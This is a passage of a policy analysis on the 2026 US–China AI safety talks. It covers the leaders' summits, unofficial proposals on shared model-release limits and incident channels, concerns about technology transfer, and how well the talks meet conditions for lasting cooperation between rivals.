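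Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the meeting. China's account mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

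| Meeting | What both governments published | What only one side claimed | Misuse by non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had exchanged views on AI risks | US: it raised misuse by China. China: it objected to American restrictions | Not named |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in either summary of the summit | US: a protocol on best practices. China: agreement to hold a dialogue | Named by Bessent on television |
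| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a November exchange and an incident channel | US: the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not named |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared text on AI is known | US: "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions. China: Xi's call for coordination on safety | Not named |

### The round planned for 27 November

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed another round of talks for 27 November. The talks would again take place within the trade-consultation mechanism, and the two teams were still settling the agenda and participants.

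No known public report confirms that the November round happened, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The lack of news is weak evidence that they cancelled it, because Beijing took four days to confirm May's agreement and announced September's round at a routine press conference about trade. But the November round can't yet be counted as progress.

### What the unofficial dialogue proposes

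The Brookings–Tsinghua participants are more specific than their governments. Kyle Chan makes three proposals, building on remarks that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, made at the dialogue:

1. The two countries would agree on safety guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on what a model may tell users about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. This is meant to prevent "safety arbitrage" between them.
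2. They would exchange information about people who try to misuse AI. Someone who puts some questions to an American model and others to a Chinese one might look harmless to both companies until they compared records.
3. They would set up formal and informal emergency contacts, which officials would also use in quiet periods for regular exchanges about new risks.

Qi Haotian, who broadly agrees with Chan, sets three conditions for cooperation. It should focus on specific high-risk uses, so that the two governments need not agree on political values. It should also proceed in small, separate steps and not hold back economic development. His suggested first steps include parallel limits in both countries on AI models' answers to chemical and biological questions, technical exchanges between regulators, and unofficial discussions of hypothetical crises.

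Parallel steps by rival powers have worked well in the past. The superpowers vaccinated people mostly in different countries, and the navies off Somalia ran their own convoys on a shared timetable. An American and a Chinese regulator could likewise give their own countries' AI companies the same list of biological help that models must not provide, without seeing the other country's models.

Users can retrain open-weight models to remove limits on answers, so those limits would prevent arbitrage only between services that companies run themselves. Preventing all arbitrage would require a rule about which models companies may release, which would probably violate Qi's condition about development. The proposals do not resolve this conflict.

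Qi's small steps may also be too slow. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the first round of the new dialogue, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

Zheng and Michael O'Hanlon both doubt that a bilateral deal is enough. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree on "red lines" and then take them to the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. O'Hanlon thinks the measures will work only if the major powers stop turning advanced technologies against each other, and he even urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement. The smallpox campaign is evidence that cooperation can work without easing the wider rivalry, since it succeeded while the superpowers went on arming. But it relied much less on technology that either of them wanted to keep from the other.

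### An incident channel without a definition

The governments have adopted only one of Chan's three proposals, the emergency contact, and they have not said what it is for. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also cited in the explainer, thinks a hotline would help if AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, because it is unclear how else either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate.

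A channel for AI incidents suits hacking better than disease outbreaks. Investigators can often tell within days that software carried out an intrusion. Doctors first have to identify an unfamiliar infection, and it may then take months to learn whether the person who made it used a chatbot. If officials use the channel only after they have found that AI played a part in an attack, they will be too late to help with an outbreak. They could avoid this by letting either side call about any suspicious outbreak, whatever its cause. The WHO already receives reports of outbreaks, but a government that suspects its rival of an attack may want an answer directly from the rival.

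### Does talking pass technology to China?

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, argues that engagement passes technology to China. This objection is strongest for testing. Anyone who learns how testers get the best performance out of a model can use the same methods to improve another, and the test results also show where the leading American models are strong. Bessent has put testing on the agenda and expects the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

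American politicians are divided over the talks, and not neatly along party lines. Semafor reports that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, is open to a channel with China but wants to see the details. Others expect a dialogue to backfire.

One reply is that the danger depends on the topic. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues made this case in a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked whether joint work in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They concluded that rivals may be able to work together on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols. They based this on reasoning about the technology, because rivals have done hardly any joint work that could be studied.

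By that standard, the governments could safely agree on an incident-reporting procedure or a list of pathogens. They could also agree on which biological abilities developers must test for and what result should stop a release, as long as each country wrote its own test questions and kept them secret. That would reveal little beyond what American companies already publish about their safety thresholds. Exchanging test questions and techniques would reveal far more, and on the rough scores given earlier, a government that weighs its rival's advantage as heavily as its own gain should refuse.

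The objection also assumes that refusing to talk would keep the technology at home. China can already download published research, hire people trained in America and, according to American companies, steal their technology. The only drawback of the talks is what China learns directly from them. Similarly, China's navy learned far more from its voyages off Somalia than from its dealings with the Americans.

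### Safety talks and chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. On his return, Trump said he would sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none.

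Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports his view, along with Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins". If Chinese officials share Cui's view, they may regard any American safety proposal as another technology control. Bessent has given them some reason to, by saying that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. To that extent, he treats Chinese models as a threat, as well as the third parties who misuse them.

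Despite the controls, Xi has met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. The controls may even have made talking easier for the Americans. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions, though Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cooperation on a shared pathogen list also looks feasible under Grieco's formula, because both countries would gain about equally from it.

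The nuclear precedent is less encouraging, since official work on nuclear security dwindled after the American export restrictions of 2018. The AI talks could dwindle too if Beijing decides it gains nothing by cooperating.

Suspicion of spying also threatens the talks. In 1999, accusations of espionage concerning the laboratories doing the joint work ended the laboratory exchanges.

### The talks against the historical conditions

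The table applies the nine tests used for the historical cases to the AI talks as they stood after the Shenzhen meeting.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger both sides fear | Partly | The United States has made DNA screening a condition of research grants; China has only voluntary guidance on this danger |
| Agreed definition | Partly | Both governments list dangerous pathogens, but they have not defined an AI incident and disagree about who is a terrorist |
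| Neutral third body | No | No outside organisation has a known part in the talks |
| Insulated experts | No | A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier lead the talks, inside trade negotiations |
| Leaders' backing | Yes | Trump and Xi have both publicly endorsed joint work on AI risks |
| Money from one side | No | Neither pays for the other's part |
| Equal capability | Yes | Each can restrict its own companies without foreign help |
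| Little military leakage | Unknown | The two sides have not yet exchanged anything technical that is publicly known |
| Countable results | No | No attack of this kind is known, so a fall in attacks cannot show success |

On these ratings, the talks most resemble the US–China nuclear security work and the counterterrorism cooperation, which both lapsed, matching each on four conditions. They match Nunn–Lugar and the AIDS effort on three, and smallpox and piracy, the two efforts that lasted, on only two. Changing a few ratings would change this order, and an arrangement can come to meet more conditions as it develops. The smallpox campaign would have scored badly in 1959, when it had little money and no American support.

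Cooperation between rivals has lasted when both sides feared the same threat and their experts were shielded from other disputes. The US–China talks only partly meet the first condition and do not meet the second. Bessent and He also handle tariffs, farm purchases and investment, so a quarrel over any of these could postpone a meeting about pathogens. They could delegate the biological work to health and biosecurity specialists and allow them to keep working between summits, but neither government is known to have done so.

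The two countries' cooperation against illegal drugs is a partial counterexample, because it has produced results despite its connection to trade. China's list of September outcomes includes joint cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, with dozens of arrests in the two countries. Police can work from a list of banned substances without agreeing on politics, and private firms sell the ingredients, as they do with DNA. Trump credits this cooperation with a 97 percent fall in fentanyl arriving by sea, but that figure is a poor guide to the total supply, because most of the fentanyl that American officers seize comes overland from Mexico.

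Washington obtained that help partly through pressure, putting a special tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in 2025 and halving it after Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. Fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, which gave American officials an obvious reason to put it ahead of other trade demands. AI-enabled bioterrorism has no known victims, so it would be easier to drop from the agenda when the two sides needed to settle something else.
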